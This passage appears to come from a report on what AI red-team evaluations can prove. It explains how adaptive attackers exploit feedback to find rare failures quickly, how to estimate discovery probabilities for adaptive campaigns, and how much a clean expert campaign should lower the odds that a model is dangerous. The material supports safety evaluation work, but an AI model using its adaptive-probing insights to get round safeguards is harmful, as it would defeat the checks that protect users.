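All these probabilities apply to someone who tests the system as the testers did. An attacker learns from each attempt, concentrates on whatever seems to be working, and repeats or publishes any attack that succeeds. A failure that occurs once in ten million ordinary uses can then occur thousands of times a day.

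An attacker who learns from the model's replies can also find a rare failure quickly. Suppose a model fails only when a message contains a particular seven-digit number. A random guess has a one in ten million chance of being right. If the model's replies reveal whether each digit is right, the attacker needs at most 70 guesses.

Estimates from past tests are inaccurate when the search adapts to what it has already found. Lee and Böhme tried three estimators on a fuzzer that, like AFL, uses its earlier successes to generate new tests. One gave discovery probabilities that were typically about 2,600 times too low. Their own estimator, the most accurate of the three, gave figures about 33 times too high.

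*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends counting a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, because an expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, has not run 100 independent tests. Lee and Böhme's method can be applied to campaigns counted this way. If six of 20 independent campaigns each found something that no other campaign did, the next campaign of the same kind has about a 30 percent chance of finding something new. This estimate does not apply to an attacker with more time, more skill or better access.

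A skilled campaign that finds nothing can be much stronger evidence of safety than a set of fixed prompts that produces no failures. If the campaign would succeed against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones, finding nothing multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 0.11. It would take about 4,400 fixed prompts without a failure to lower the odds as much, if the harm rate is 0.1 percent for a dangerous model and 0.05 percent for an acceptable one. If the campaign would also succeed against 85 percent of acceptable models, the factor is only 0.67. These success rates are illustrative. To measure the rate for dangerous models, a company would need to run the campaign against a model known to be dangerous. The rate for acceptable models is even harder to establish.

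### Choosing a number for the decision

| Question before release | Quantity to use | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| How much repair work is probably left? | Estimated total, read as a lower bound | How often the failures occur and how severe they are |
| Is more testing of the same kind worth its cost? | Discovery probability, or expected new failures per team | Failures that this kind of testing cannot reach |
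| How often could ordinary users meet a given harm? | Upper limit on the harm rate, from prompts typical of real use | Deliberate attacks |
| How far should a clean test reassure us? | Factor by which it changes the odds | Harm rates other than the two compared |
| Could an attacker cause severe harm? | Results of independent adaptive campaigns | Attackers who are better than the testers |

More of the same testing can be a poor use of money even when a model hasn't been shown to be safe enough to release. A company may find that another month of testing would reveal only a few minor failures, while its upper limit on the risk of a severe harm is still far above what it can accept. It would do better to pay for independent campaigns aimed at the severe harm, and to restrict access to the model until they are finished.
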